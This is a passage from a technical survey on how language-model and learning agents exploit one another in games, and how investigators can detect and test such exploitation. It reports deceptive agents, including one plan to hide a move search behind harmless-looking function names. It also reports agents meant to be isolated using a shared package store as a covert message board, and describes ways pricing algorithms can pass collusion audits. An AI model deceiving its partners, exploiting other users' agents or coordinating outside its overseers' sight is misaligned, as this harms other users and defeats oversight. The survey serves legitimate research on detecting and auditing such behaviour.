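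In both studies, a copy inherited only the original agent's attitude, not its program, so an especially successful aggressive program could not spread. If users copied a successful agent's prompt or code, selection could favour exploiters much more effective than the average aggressive strategy in these experiments.

### Programs that can read each other

Agents may be able to protect themselves if they can see how their partners will decide. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing its moves. This lets a program cooperate only with programs it expects to cooperate in return.

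Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied such games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using agents based on a single model, Kimi-K2. In each of ten stages, an agent wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into a program, which played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, the agent could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each pairing was repeated with ten random seeds.

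The two games were the standard prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

The agents differed only in their instructions:

- Payoff maximisers (PM) had to maximise their final score, be efficient and strategic, and defend against attempts to reduce it.
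- Cooperative payoff maximisers (CPM) had to maximise their score in the most cooperative way available. They were not to manipulate, deceive or harm their opponent, but could defend themselves against exploitation.
- Deceptive payoff maximisers (DPM) had to maximise their score and could mislead their opponent when this helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner plot the average payoffs for each pairing but don't list the values. They then use these averages in the replicator equation, treating the three types as strategies.

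| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-earning type | Varies with the opponent | PM |
| Most profitable opponent | Generally CPM | Generally CPM |
| Exploitation of CPM agents | Moderate | Moderate |
| Surviving type | CPM or DPM, depending on the starting mix | PM, from every mix of the three types |

Agents permitted to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents, although GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that only this type regularly used feints. In one such feint, a deceptive agent's plan for the Coin Game proposed hiding a search through possible moves behind harmless-looking function names.

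The prisoner's dilemma has two stable states, so CPM agents can keep out a few deceptive newcomers, and DPM agents are protected in the same way once they are common. But a population of only DPM agents has no separate group of cooperators to exploit.

In the Coin Game, PM agents eliminate the agents they exploit, just as extortioners do when they recognise each other. The winning instruction was the plainest of the three and probably the closest to what an ordinary user would give.

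Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies resembling tit-for-tat are effective and easy to program. Programs for that game became simpler over the ten stages, while those for the Coin Game mostly became more complex. In both games, programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first stage and relied more on the history of play afterwards. The results may therefore be due more to repeated adaptation than to programs reading each other's code during a match.

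The replicator analysis treats the measured averages as exact and assumes they stay the same as the population changes. Each average comes from only ten runs of a pairing, and small errors could move the boundary between the two outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. They could also reverse the direction of selection where two types earn nearly the same.

### Larger groups

Retaliation is less effective when agents cannot tell who exploited them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user chose one of three models and asked for a collective or selfish strategy. Users then compared their payoffs with those of random peers and tended to copy the model and attitude of those who had earned more.

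In one of the three games, each agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all $n$ members, so a contributor gets back $2/n$ of its own unit. This is 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. If all but one member of a group of 64 contribute, the free rider earns 2.97 and each contributor earns 1.97. Everyone would earn 2 if all contributed, and 1 if nobody did.

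Unlike the aggressive agents in the prisoner's dilemma, the free rider gains more than it would from full cooperation, at the others' expense. In the larger groups, selection led to populations dominated by selfish agents, with low payoffs overall. The selfish agents in such a population exploit any remaining contributors but gain little, because there are so few contributions to share.

Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts this result with the success of cooperation in populations of 12 and suggests that the selection rule or population size could explain the difference. The games may matter as much. In a two-player game, an agent can defect against the partner that exploited it. In the larger groups, agents saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round, so withholding a contribution punished everyone.

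### Biases that appear only in groups

Harmful group behaviour can also arise without selection. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents from populations of 24 copies of the same model. Each agent in a pair chose a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent was given only the record of its own last five games and was not told that it belonged to a population. The populations settled on a shared letter for all four models tested, and within 15 rounds for three of them.

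Some letters became conventions much more often than others, even when agents with no history chose between them evenly. In a test with only Q and M, agents using Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which was not significantly different from half, and 56.3% of the time by their third.

The bias came from the way agents responded to failed matches. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. This difference made M slightly more common, so agents that chose M were more likely to match, and agents almost always repeated a choice that had matched.

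Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. Their experiment supports a limited version of the broader claim that agents which seem safe individually can form an unsafe population. Single agents already responded unevenly to certain histories, but a test without any history did not reveal this. Testing them on the right histories would have found the problem, although testers might not know in advance which histories a population will produce.

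The experiment with 512 users supports the claim in another way. An agent that looks after its own user may be doing what that user asked, but a large group of such agents can leave everyone worse off. Testing each agent on more histories would not prevent this harm, which comes from the incentives in the game.

Ashery and colleagues also measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention. They added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B, depending on the model and the established letter. With Llama 3.1 70B, populations abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed minority. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%.

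The 2% figure corresponds to one agent in a population of 48. However, the Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five, which probably made their convention easier to overturn. The wide range therefore reflects differences in the experiments as well as in the models.

No agent exploited another in this game, because both agents received the same reward for a match. A committed minority might also be able to impose or end an unequal convention, such as the 70–30 split between labelled groups. The thresholds would probably differ, because agents that benefit from an unequal convention would lose more by giving it up.

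*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied the conventions coding agents develop for sharing a scarce resource. The agents worked on separate tasks with private deadlines and had to negotiate for time on a single machine. Agents that remembered earlier tasks developed lasting rules for allocating time and sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to keep a promise. Some also formed coalitions that favoured their members over outsiders with similar needs.

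Kumar and colleagues found that an agent that started with more credits to bid won more often early on, but not later. This suggests that agents can adapt to a richer competitor, but it doesn't show whether agents shut out by a coalition can recover their share.

### From simulations to deployed agents

Most of these experiments assigned agents an attitude and then measured how well it performed. They therefore provide little evidence about how many users would ask for aggression or deception, or whether agents would develop them without being asked. They also cover a small and changing set of models. OpenAI's model came last in Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game, but a newer OpenAI model was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

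The selection experiments also assume that higher game payoffs make an agent more likely to be copied. Real users may care about other things, such as price and reliability, and may not know how much their agent earned at others' expense. Platforms can ban agents that harm other users, which would make exploitation less profitable. But if users never see the harm, selection could favour exploitation more consistently than in these simulations.

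Short runs are another limitation. The Donor Game lasted ten generations, and the simulations with populations of 12 stopped as soon as one attitude took over. Neither design tests whether exploiters and their victims would coexist over a long period as new strategies kept appearing.

Nobody has yet shown that a deployed population of language-model agents is in a stable exploitative state. Automated systems have harmed outsiders, however. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that accidentally overloaded small code-hosting websites while collecting training data for language models, taking some of them offline. This case does not show that the harm would continue if the websites or the crawlers' operators adapted.

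Agents have also developed conventions outside experiments designed to study them. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages as a message board. The agents invented signals for managing shared files and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments. The incident is evidence of unplanned coordination among real agents, but not of one group exploiting another over a long period.

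## Detecting exploitation from records of play

An investigator checking whether deployed agents exploit one another would usually have to work from logs of their moves and payoffs, without seeing the rules that produced them. The obvious first step is to look for agents that earn less than others in a similar position, though payoff gaps have many causes and exploitation does not always produce a visible gap.

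### What a payoff gap can show

In short records, luck can produce large gaps in average score. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a 20-round match between Extort-2 and a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Extort-2 averaged 2.55 points a round and the alternating player 1.80. If both players had chosen every move by coin toss, their averages would have differed by at least this much in 43% of matches. Over 2,000 rounds, chance would almost never produce such a gap in average score.

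A longer record averages out luck but not differences in circumstances. In a pricing example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller's cost per unit is 0.1 and the other's is 0.2. At the most profitable competitive prices, they earn 0.159 and 0.114 a round. The first seller earns more because its costs are lower, and neither exploits the other.

Skill also produces payoff gaps, so the highest-scoring agent is not necessarily an exploiter. In the same study's tournament of 204 strategies, the winner averaged 2.94 a turn and always-defect averaged 1.81. Yet the winner outscored its partner in only 23% of its matches, while always-defect did so in 93%. The winner was one of the more cooperative strategies, and it came first because it cooperated successfully with most partners.

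Comparing partners within each match avoids this mistake but can still mislead. As D'Arcangelo and colleagues point out, most equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma give one player a higher payoff than the other, so a payoff gap is weak evidence of which strategy produced it. A player's role can also matter. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace partners. In groups where this player did not extort, the player and its partners all averaged 22.1 cents, so power alone created no gap. A gap appeared only in groups with an extortioner.

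Part of that gap follows from the definition, because the experimenters counted powerful players as extortioners only if they cooperated less than their partners. A more informative comparison is between extortioners' partners and people in the same position elsewhere, and the extortioners' partners did earn less. This still isn't conclusive, since some powerful players may have turned to extortion because their partners happened to be compliant.

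Equal payoffs don't rule out exploitation either, as the stable mixture of extortioners and unconditional cooperators showed.

### Estimating extortion from moves

Moves contain information that payoffs don't. Extortion strategies respond to each outcome in a distinctive way, and one can check whether an agent responds similarly, even if its rule is much more complicated.

The method starts by counting how often the agent cooperated after each of the four outcomes. This gives estimates of the four memory-one probabilities $p_R$, $p_S$, $p_T$ and $p_P$. In the standard game, an extortion strategy satisfies

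$$(p_R - 1,\; p_S - 1,\; p_T,\; p_P) = \alpha\,(2, -1, 4, 0) + \beta\,(2, 4, -1, 0).$$

The first list on the right contains the agent's own surplus over P after each outcome, and the second contains its partner's. Real records rarely fit exactly, so the method finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. This minimum is the SSE, short for sum of squared errors, and the estimated extortion factor is $\chi = -\beta/\alpha$. With

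$$a = 2(p_R-1) - (p_S-1) + 4p_T, \qquad b = 2(p_R-1) + 4(p_S-1) - p_T,$$

the best fit is

$$\alpha = \frac{21a + 4b}{425}, \qquad \beta = \frac{4a + 21b}{425}.$$

An agent is suspect if $\chi$ is above 1 and the SSE is low. The investigator has to choose how low.

In the 20-round match, Extort-2 cooperated two out of two times after mutual cooperation, one out of five after its partner had exploited it, three out of eight after it had exploited its partner, and zero out of four after mutual defection. The estimated rates are (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0), which give $a = 2.3$ and $b = -3.575$, and so $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = -0.155$. The estimated extortion factor is 1.94, close to the true value of 2. The nearest pattern that fits the equation exactly is (0.85, 0.30, 0.475, 0). The first three observed rates differ from it by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, so the SSE is $0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01$, or about 0.04.

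This accuracy is partly luck. The second estimated rate is 30 percentage points too low, and the record contains only two responses to mutual cooperation. If just one of those responses had been cooperation, with the other rates unchanged, the estimate of $\chi$ would have been 10.

Long records are much more reliable. To validate the method, its developers ran matches of 2,000 turns and repeated each match 60 times. Strategies with true extortion factors of 2, 4 and 10 had measured factors of 2.00, 4.00 and 10.01.

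### The method applied to an exploitative pair

The lopsided pair of strategies that two identical learners developed is a harder case, since neither player set out to extort. The exploiter cooperates 38% of the time after its partner cooperates and 1% of the time after its partner defects. The exploited player's rates are 98% and 54%. The next table gives the results for this pair and some familiar strategies, using their exact probabilities.

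| Strategy | $\chi$ | SSE |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 25 | 0.02 |
| Exploited player | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Extort-2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Always-defect | −2.89 | 0.06 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 16 | 1.24 |
| Always-cooperate | 0.06 | 1.24 |

The method separates the two players clearly. The exploiter fits the extortion pattern better than Extort-2 did in its own 20-round record. The exploited player has an extortion factor below 1 and fits the pattern badly, mostly because it often cooperates after mutual defection, which an extortioner never does.

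Identifying an extortioner requires both $\chi$ and SSE. Win-stay, lose-shift has a high $\chi$, but its SSE is so large that $\chi$ is meaningless. Always-defect has a low SSE because a very demanding extortioner also defects most of the time, so only the negative $\chi$ of always-defect distinguishes the two.

That negative value also means the method would not flag an agent that always defects against a partner that always cooperates. Such an agent earns 5 a round and leaves its partner nothing, which is worse for the partner than any extortion strategy. The language-model shaper that exploited its partner in the prisoner's dilemma would also look like a plain defector. The method detects extortion, which works by rewarding the victim's cooperation, but misses exploitation that offers the victim no reward.

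The exploiter's $\chi$ of 25 also poorly predicts how payoffs are divided because, unlike a true extortioner, the exploiter does not enforce a fixed ratio between its surplus and its opponent's. Its surplus is 11.7 times the exploited player's, but would be about 23 times an unconditional cooperator's and 6.6 times that of a player that alternates.

The estimate of $\chi$ is also unstable, because $\chi$ has $\alpha$ in its denominator and $\alpha$ is close to zero for this strategy. If the exploiter returned cooperation 37% of the time instead of 38%, $\chi$ would be 37, and at 39% it would be 20. Below about 35%, $\alpha$ changes sign and the exploiter looks like a defector.

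An estimate of this rate from 100 rounds has a standard error of about six percentage points. More than a quarter of such records would give a negative $\chi$, leading an investigator to clear the exploiter wrongly. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 3,600 rounds, and the exploiter's strategy would have to stay the same throughout, which it may not if the agents are still learning.

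### Why one partner is not enough

An agent may also behave differently with different partners, as the tournament's most successful strategies did. The table shows averages over all the opponents each strategy met, except for $\chi$, which is a median.

| Strategy | Rank | Score per turn | Matches won | Turns of mutual defection | Median $\chi$ | Mean SSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% | 0.06 | 1.06 |
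| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% | 0.06 | 1.17 |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Always-defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% | −2.89 | 0.06 |

According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the top scorers cooperated with one another and extorted many of the weaker strategies. Their developers had trained them to maximise their score, not to extort. Extort-2 applied the same extortionate rule to every partner and spent most of its time in mutual defection.

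Testing the top scorer only against another strong strategy would have shown reliable cooperation and missed the extortion. Averaging over partners hides the extortion almost as well, because the top scorer's median $\chi$ equals that of an unconditional cooperator. Investigators therefore need separate results for each partner, including weak ones that rarely retaliate.

Selection may make this problem worse. The 2019 version of *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* fed the tournament's payoffs into the replicator equation, and only high-ranking strategies survived. Survivors tended to have a high SSE against most partners and a low SSE against a few, a pattern that averaging across partners is most likely to hide.

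However, an agent's SSE can vary even when it treats all its partners the same way. If an outcome never occurs in a match, the method uses the agent's overall rate of cooperation in place of the missing response. Two players who cooperate throughout never show how they would answer a defection, so each gets rates of (1, 1, 1, 1) and an SSE of 1.24. Tit-for-tat follows the same rule against everyone, and that rule has an SSE of exactly zero, but its average SSE in the tournament was 0.77. Much of the variation came from which responses its partners provoked.

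The case against the top scorers is stronger because they outscored their partners in more than a fifth of matches, which tit-for-tat can never do. But peaceful records still don't show how an agent would treat a partner it could exploit. The study suggests adding random mistakes to the game so that every outcome occurs.

### Auditing for regret

Estimating an extortion factor works only in games with a known extortion pattern. Regret is more general because it can be calculated for any game whose payoffs are known. Hartline and colleagues propose using it to audit sellers' pricing algorithms. A seller passes if its record has low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. They reason that a seller responding as well as it can to market conditions is competing, whatever its rivals do.

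For each round, the seller has to log three things:

- the probability with which its algorithm would have chosen each price;
- the price it actually posted;
- the quantity it sold.

The auditor also needs to know what the seller would have sold at other prices, which it can only estimate from the log. Suppose a seller posts a price of 0.5 with probability 0.1 and would sell 0.3 units at that price. In rounds when the seller posts 0.5, the auditor divides 0.3 by 0.1 and records 3. In all other rounds, the auditor records 0 for that price. Over many rounds, the average approaches 0.3, the correct value.

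With these estimates, the auditor calculates the seller's swap regret:

$$\text{regret}(c) = \sum_{p}\max_{q}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^t(p)\big[(q-c)\,x^t(q) - (p-c)\,x^t(p)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the price that replaces $p$, $\pi^t(p)$ is the probability of posting $p$ in round $t$, $x^t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would sell at that price, and $c$ is the seller's cost per unit. If the auditor knows only a range for $c$, the auditor gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by using the cost in that range that makes the seller's regret lowest.

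The audit then adds a margin of error and compares the total with twice a target $r$. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the chance of error that the auditor accepts. A seller fails with the same probability if its regret is at least $2r$ at every cost in the range. The number of rounds that suffices is

$$T = 2\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha},$$

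where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price and $\pi_{\min}$ the smallest probability with which the seller posts any price.

For example, with ten prices up to 1, each posted at least 1% of the time, a target of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 6.8 billion rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would take more than 200 years to complete them. Posting unusual prices more often would supply data faster, but it lowers profit and so adds to regret. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions.

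Hartline mentions ordinary regret as a possible weaker standard for sellers, but it would allow some collusion that swap regret detects. In an example from the 2024 paper, seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn seller 1 more than this combination, so seller 1 has no ordinary regret. It does have swap regret, because it could earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66.

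### Missing prices and unknown costs

The original audit could not assess sellers that never post certain prices, such as a seller that always chooses 2.99 over 3.00. In their 2025 refinement, Hartline and colleagues make the assumption about demand at each missing price that is least favourable to the seller. Since demand never rises with price, demand at a missing price can be at most what it was at the next lower price the seller posted, so the auditor assumes the two are equal. If the seller posted no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

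This leaves the burden of proof with the seller. A seller that posted the same price in every round would fail the audit, even if that price were perfectly competitive, because the auditor would assume that it could have charged more without losing customers. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit that reliably catches lasting regret can be more lenient than this one.

Passing an audit covers only the period on record. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the coin selects the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues' audit would pass the seller, and they prove that no audit based on such records could estimate the regret of the coin-tossing algorithm as a whole.

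The audit has a more serious weakness when the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 for a million rounds. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the auditor sets the regret limit at 0.006 and considers a cost of 0.3 possible, the seller passes.

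Given the demand in this example, whether the seller is overcharging depends on its cost. If its cost is 0.1, it could raise its profit from 0.169 to 0.176 a round by cutting its price from 0.60 to 0.50. If its cost is 0.3, 0.60 is already its best price. A low-cost seller that overcharges therefore leaves the same record as a high-cost seller that prices honestly. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate costs separately, and that companies selling pricing software log the costs their customers enter.

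The simulation also left out part of the full audit, because Hartline and colleagues compared the estimates directly with the limit, without the margin of error. Their sellers experimented in only 1% of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the formal margin after a million rounds would be about 150. The highest possible price is 0.95, so a margin that large would have made every seller fail, including competitive ones.

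### What regret measures in other games

Collusion among sellers is cooperation at the buyers' expense, so an audit that penalises cooperation suits that market, but it gives misleading results in a game where cooperation benefits everyone involved. The table shows each player's regret per round. Swap regret and ordinary regret are the same in every case.

| Pattern | Payoffs | Regret |
|---|---|---|
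| Both players defect | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Exploiter and exploited player | 3.19 and 1.19 | 0.41 and 0.81 |
| Extort-2 and a full cooperator | 3.50 and 2.25 | 1.50 and 1.75 |
| Both players cooperate | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Chicken, one goes straight and the other swerves | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's regret is the amount it gives up by not always defecting. Against the same moves by its partner, the exploiter would have earned 3.60 by always defecting, 0.41 more than it did. The exploited player would have earned 2.00, 0.81 more than it did. No regret threshold can single out the exploiter, because the exploited player and every pair that cooperates fully also exceed any threshold that the exploiter exceeds. Only a pair that always defects passes a strict audit.

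The audit makes the opposite mistake in Chicken. The unequal outcome is an equilibrium, so neither player has any regret, although one earns three times as much as the other. The 70–30 bargaining convention between labelled groups would pass the audit for the same reason. Regret measures how far behaviour departs from short-term self-interest, but exploitation can occur with or without that departure.

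The threat of retaliation keeps both the exploiter and its victim cooperating, but regret doesn't account for it. A record of play often doesn't show how a player would retaliate, but an investigator who can query the agents' strategies directly can find out.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a way to audit pricing algorithms for collusion once they have stopped learning. An auditor determines what each seller would charge in every situation and draws a graph with arrows leading from each situation to the next. The auditor then looks for structures associated with reward and punishment. Measures include how many of the shortest routes through the graph pass through a single situation, and how many arrows lead into the situation where prices finally settle.

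Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculated these measures for two versions of Q-learning, including the one Calvano and colleagues used. Both measures were strongly correlated with an index of collusion based on profits. The result is preliminary, and profits are an imperfect benchmark because they can also be high when sellers have failed to learn and are not punishing anyone. Testing the measures on sellers known to punish price cuts would show more directly whether the graphs reveal threats.

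## Testing whether an exploitative pattern is stable

An agent can exploit another for thousands of rounds without the pair being at an equilibrium, because some learning processes barely change for a long time and then change quickly. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found such a process in Q-learners playing the standard prisoner's dilemma. Under some settings the agents' cooperation was metastable, meaning that it lasted long enough to look stable but would eventually end without any outside push.

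The delay arises because a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken. Suppose an agent values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1, gives no weight to later rounds, and has a learning rate of 0.01. It defects with probability $1/(1+e^{(3-1)/\tau})$, where a higher $\tau$ means more experimenting. At $\tau = 0.3$, it defects about once in 800 rounds. Each defection against a cooperator earns 5 but at first raises the agent's value for defecting by only 0.04. On average, the agent needs roughly 7,000 rounds to learn that defecting pays more. At $\tau = 0.2$, it needs more than 120,000. In both cases, the agent would cooperate in almost all of the first 3,000 rounds.

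The same delay could keep a victim cooperating with its exploiter. Regret and the SSE can't show whether a pattern would last either, because an investigator calculates both from past play. To find out, the investigator has to change something.

### Searching for a better reply

The most direct test is to freeze every agent except one, train that one afresh, and measure how much its payoff rises. Adding up the largest possible gains gives a quantity called NashConv:

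$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} v_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - v_i(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the set of current strategies, $v_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ is the set of the other agents' strategies. Exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players. The name is confusing here, because an exploitative pattern that is also a Nash equilibrium has an exploitability of zero.

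The individual gains are more informative than their sum. The table gives them for patterns from earlier sections.

| Pattern | Exploiter could gain | Victim could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, one goes straight and the other swerves | 0 | 0 |
| Extort-2 and a full cooperator | 1.50 | 0 |
| Lopsided pair of identical learners, reactive strategies only | 0 | 0 |
| The same pair, any strategy | 0.08 | 0.08 |
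| Language-model shaper and naive learner, prisoner's dilemma | at most 0.04 | at least 0.90 |

If the victim could gain a lot by changing its strategy, it has failed to find a better one, as the naive language model did. If only the exploiter could gain, the pattern would break down once the exploiter started learning, unless the others adapted fast enough to punish it, as the hosts' symbionts did. A best-response search cannot detect this kind of stability because it holds the others' strategies fixed.

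A search measures the gain only over the strategies it can represent and actually finds, so its result is a lower bound on the true gain. For the lopsided pair, the measured NashConv is 0.17 if the search includes strategies that alternate between cooperating and defecting, and zero if it doesn't.

In poker, this bound can be far below the true value. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs for a two-player version with over $10^{160}$ decision points. They used a search that works out how likely the opponent is to hold each hand, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody bets again. They first tried it on a program that always calls, matching every bet whatever its cards. A perfect opponent would win about 50 big blinds a hand from this program (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory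 opening bets). The search won nothing when it could only fold or call. It won 34 big blinds a hand when it could also make bets of two sizes, and 49 when it had to wait until the third of the four betting rounds to bet.

The search also found weaknesses in programs that had looked strong in competition. The top three in the 2016 computer poker championship had finished within 0.024 big blinds a hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, along with two older competitors, and found that each would lose more than 3 big blinds a hand to its worst-case opponent, compared with 0.75 for folding every hand.

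A search that loses may still have missed an exploit. Against another program, a search with few betting options lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although the best reply using those same options would have won 0.09. When the search could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40 big blinds a hand.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced such hand-built rules with a learned search. Once the opponent is frozen, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, so they trained a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. In Go, the network and search together learned to beat a strong program that they had trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing itself. The exploit relied on the program misjudging the score at the end of the game.

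In chess, Timbers and colleagues' search beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but none of the later versions they tested. They think it never won against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest pretraining the searcher on games the target plays against itself. An investigator could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the target and check that the search finds it. If the search misses the planted weakness, its failure to find one in the real target is only weak evidence that the target has none.

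Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of test on language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first trained agents with standard reinforcement learning in three social dilemmas, and these agents learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort. They then trained other models with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that strengthens actions that help the partner if the agent has recently done well, and weakens them if it has done badly. A naive learner trained against a frozen copy of one of these models failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. This is encouraging, but a different search might still find a way to exploit the model.

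Reasoning agents may do part of the search for profitable deviations themselves. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents that update their beliefs about their partners eventually play approximate best responses to those beliefs in the situations that actually arise during play. Such an agent should not overlook a lasting opportunity to gain, but it could still be the one that swerves in Chicken.

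### Small disturbances and neutral directions

Local stability analysis asks what happens when all the agents keep learning after a small push. If $\theta$ lists all their strategy parameters and $F(\theta)$ gives the rates at which learning changes them, a small disturbance $\delta$ to a resting point follows

$$\dot\delta = J\delta, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian. Disturbances die out in directions whose eigenvalues have negative real parts and grow in directions whose eigenvalues have positive real parts. A complex pair of eigenvalues makes them spiral. When agents learn in discrete steps, disturbances die out if all eigenvalues of the update have magnitude below 1.

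This analysis can show that a victim's strategy is unstable even though it has stopped changing. Under Fujimoto and Kaneko's learning rule, a player whose probability $x$ of cooperating is exactly 1 never changes it. But the eigenvalue at that point is $-\partial u/\partial x$, which is positive whenever the player would gain by defecting, so any small decrease in $x$ would grow.

An eigenvalue of zero does not determine whether the pattern is stable. The lopsided pair has two zero eigenvalues, which correspond to movement along its surface of resting points, and random noise in learning accumulates in those directions. Suppose each update adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. In a direction where learning removes 1% of any disturbance per step, the typical deviation levels off at 0.007. In a direction with a zero eigenvalue, it reaches 0.1 after 10,000 steps and continues to grow.

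This drift could end the exploitation without any agent finding a better strategy. A straight line of resting points leads from the worked example, where the players earn 3.19 and 1.19, to a state where both cooperate 45% of the time and earn 2.15 each. Drift could also make the payoffs more unequal, until the pair reaches the edge of the surface.

A stability analysis can give the wrong answer if its equations don't accurately describe how the agents learn. Goll and colleagues show that earlier equations for Q-learning assumed that agents update the values of all their actions at every step. This assumption removed the discount factor, which sets how much weight agents give to future rewards. In the corrected model, raising this factor turns a stable resting point into a permanent oscillation, which the older equations could not have predicted.

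With neural networks, researchers usually can't write down usable equations at all. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat training as a coupled stochastic system and measure its behaviour from actual runs. In simplified form, agent $i$'s parameters follow

$$\theta^i_{h+1} = g^i(\theta^1_h, \theta^2_h) + \nu^i_h,$$

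where $g^i$ is the learning rule and $\nu^i_h$ combines the randomness from exploration, the environment and the updates themselves.

Four diagnostics can help test whether an exploitative pattern is stable. The stationary distribution describes where the parameters spend their time in the long run. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby runs separate. A negative value suggests a resting point, a value near zero suggests a cycle or a neutral direction, and a positive value suggests chaos. A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which the system was in nearly the same state. The correlation dimension is close to 0 for a single point and close to 1 for a loop.

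Over eight random seeds in the prisoner's dilemma, the exponent was about zero and the dimension 0.44, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret as a stable resting point. In matching pennies, the exponent was 0.039 and the dimension 1.15, which they interpret as cycling. Neither exponent fits their guide very well, since a resting point should give a negative exponent and a cycle should give one near zero. The exponent alone therefore can't rule out the slow drift that matters for the lopsided pair. None of the four diagnostics uses payoffs, so an investigator must check separately who gains.

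Changing a learning setting can also have different effects in different games. Raising the discount factor suppressed cycling in matching pennies (Rudd-Jones and colleagues) but caused oscillation in the prisoner's dilemma (Goll and colleagues).

Testing a small group may sometimes show whether a large one is stable. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) added noise to resting points of Q-learning and worked out when the deviations would grow. Stability depended on how much the agents explored, how opposed their payoffs were and how many neighbours each agent had, but not on the total number of agents. Their theory averages over random games with very many actions, so its results are not guaranteed to hold in a particular game.

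### Larger disturbances

A pattern may survive small disturbances and still collapse after a large one. Several kinds are worth trying, because each tests a different factor that may be sustaining the pattern.

| Disturbance | If the pattern survives | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Add newcomers | Existing agents teach newcomers the old roles | The newcomers may be too few or too similar to the others |
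| Swap roles or partners | The advantage belongs to the position or is easy to relearn | Play may change at first just because the partner is unfamiliar |
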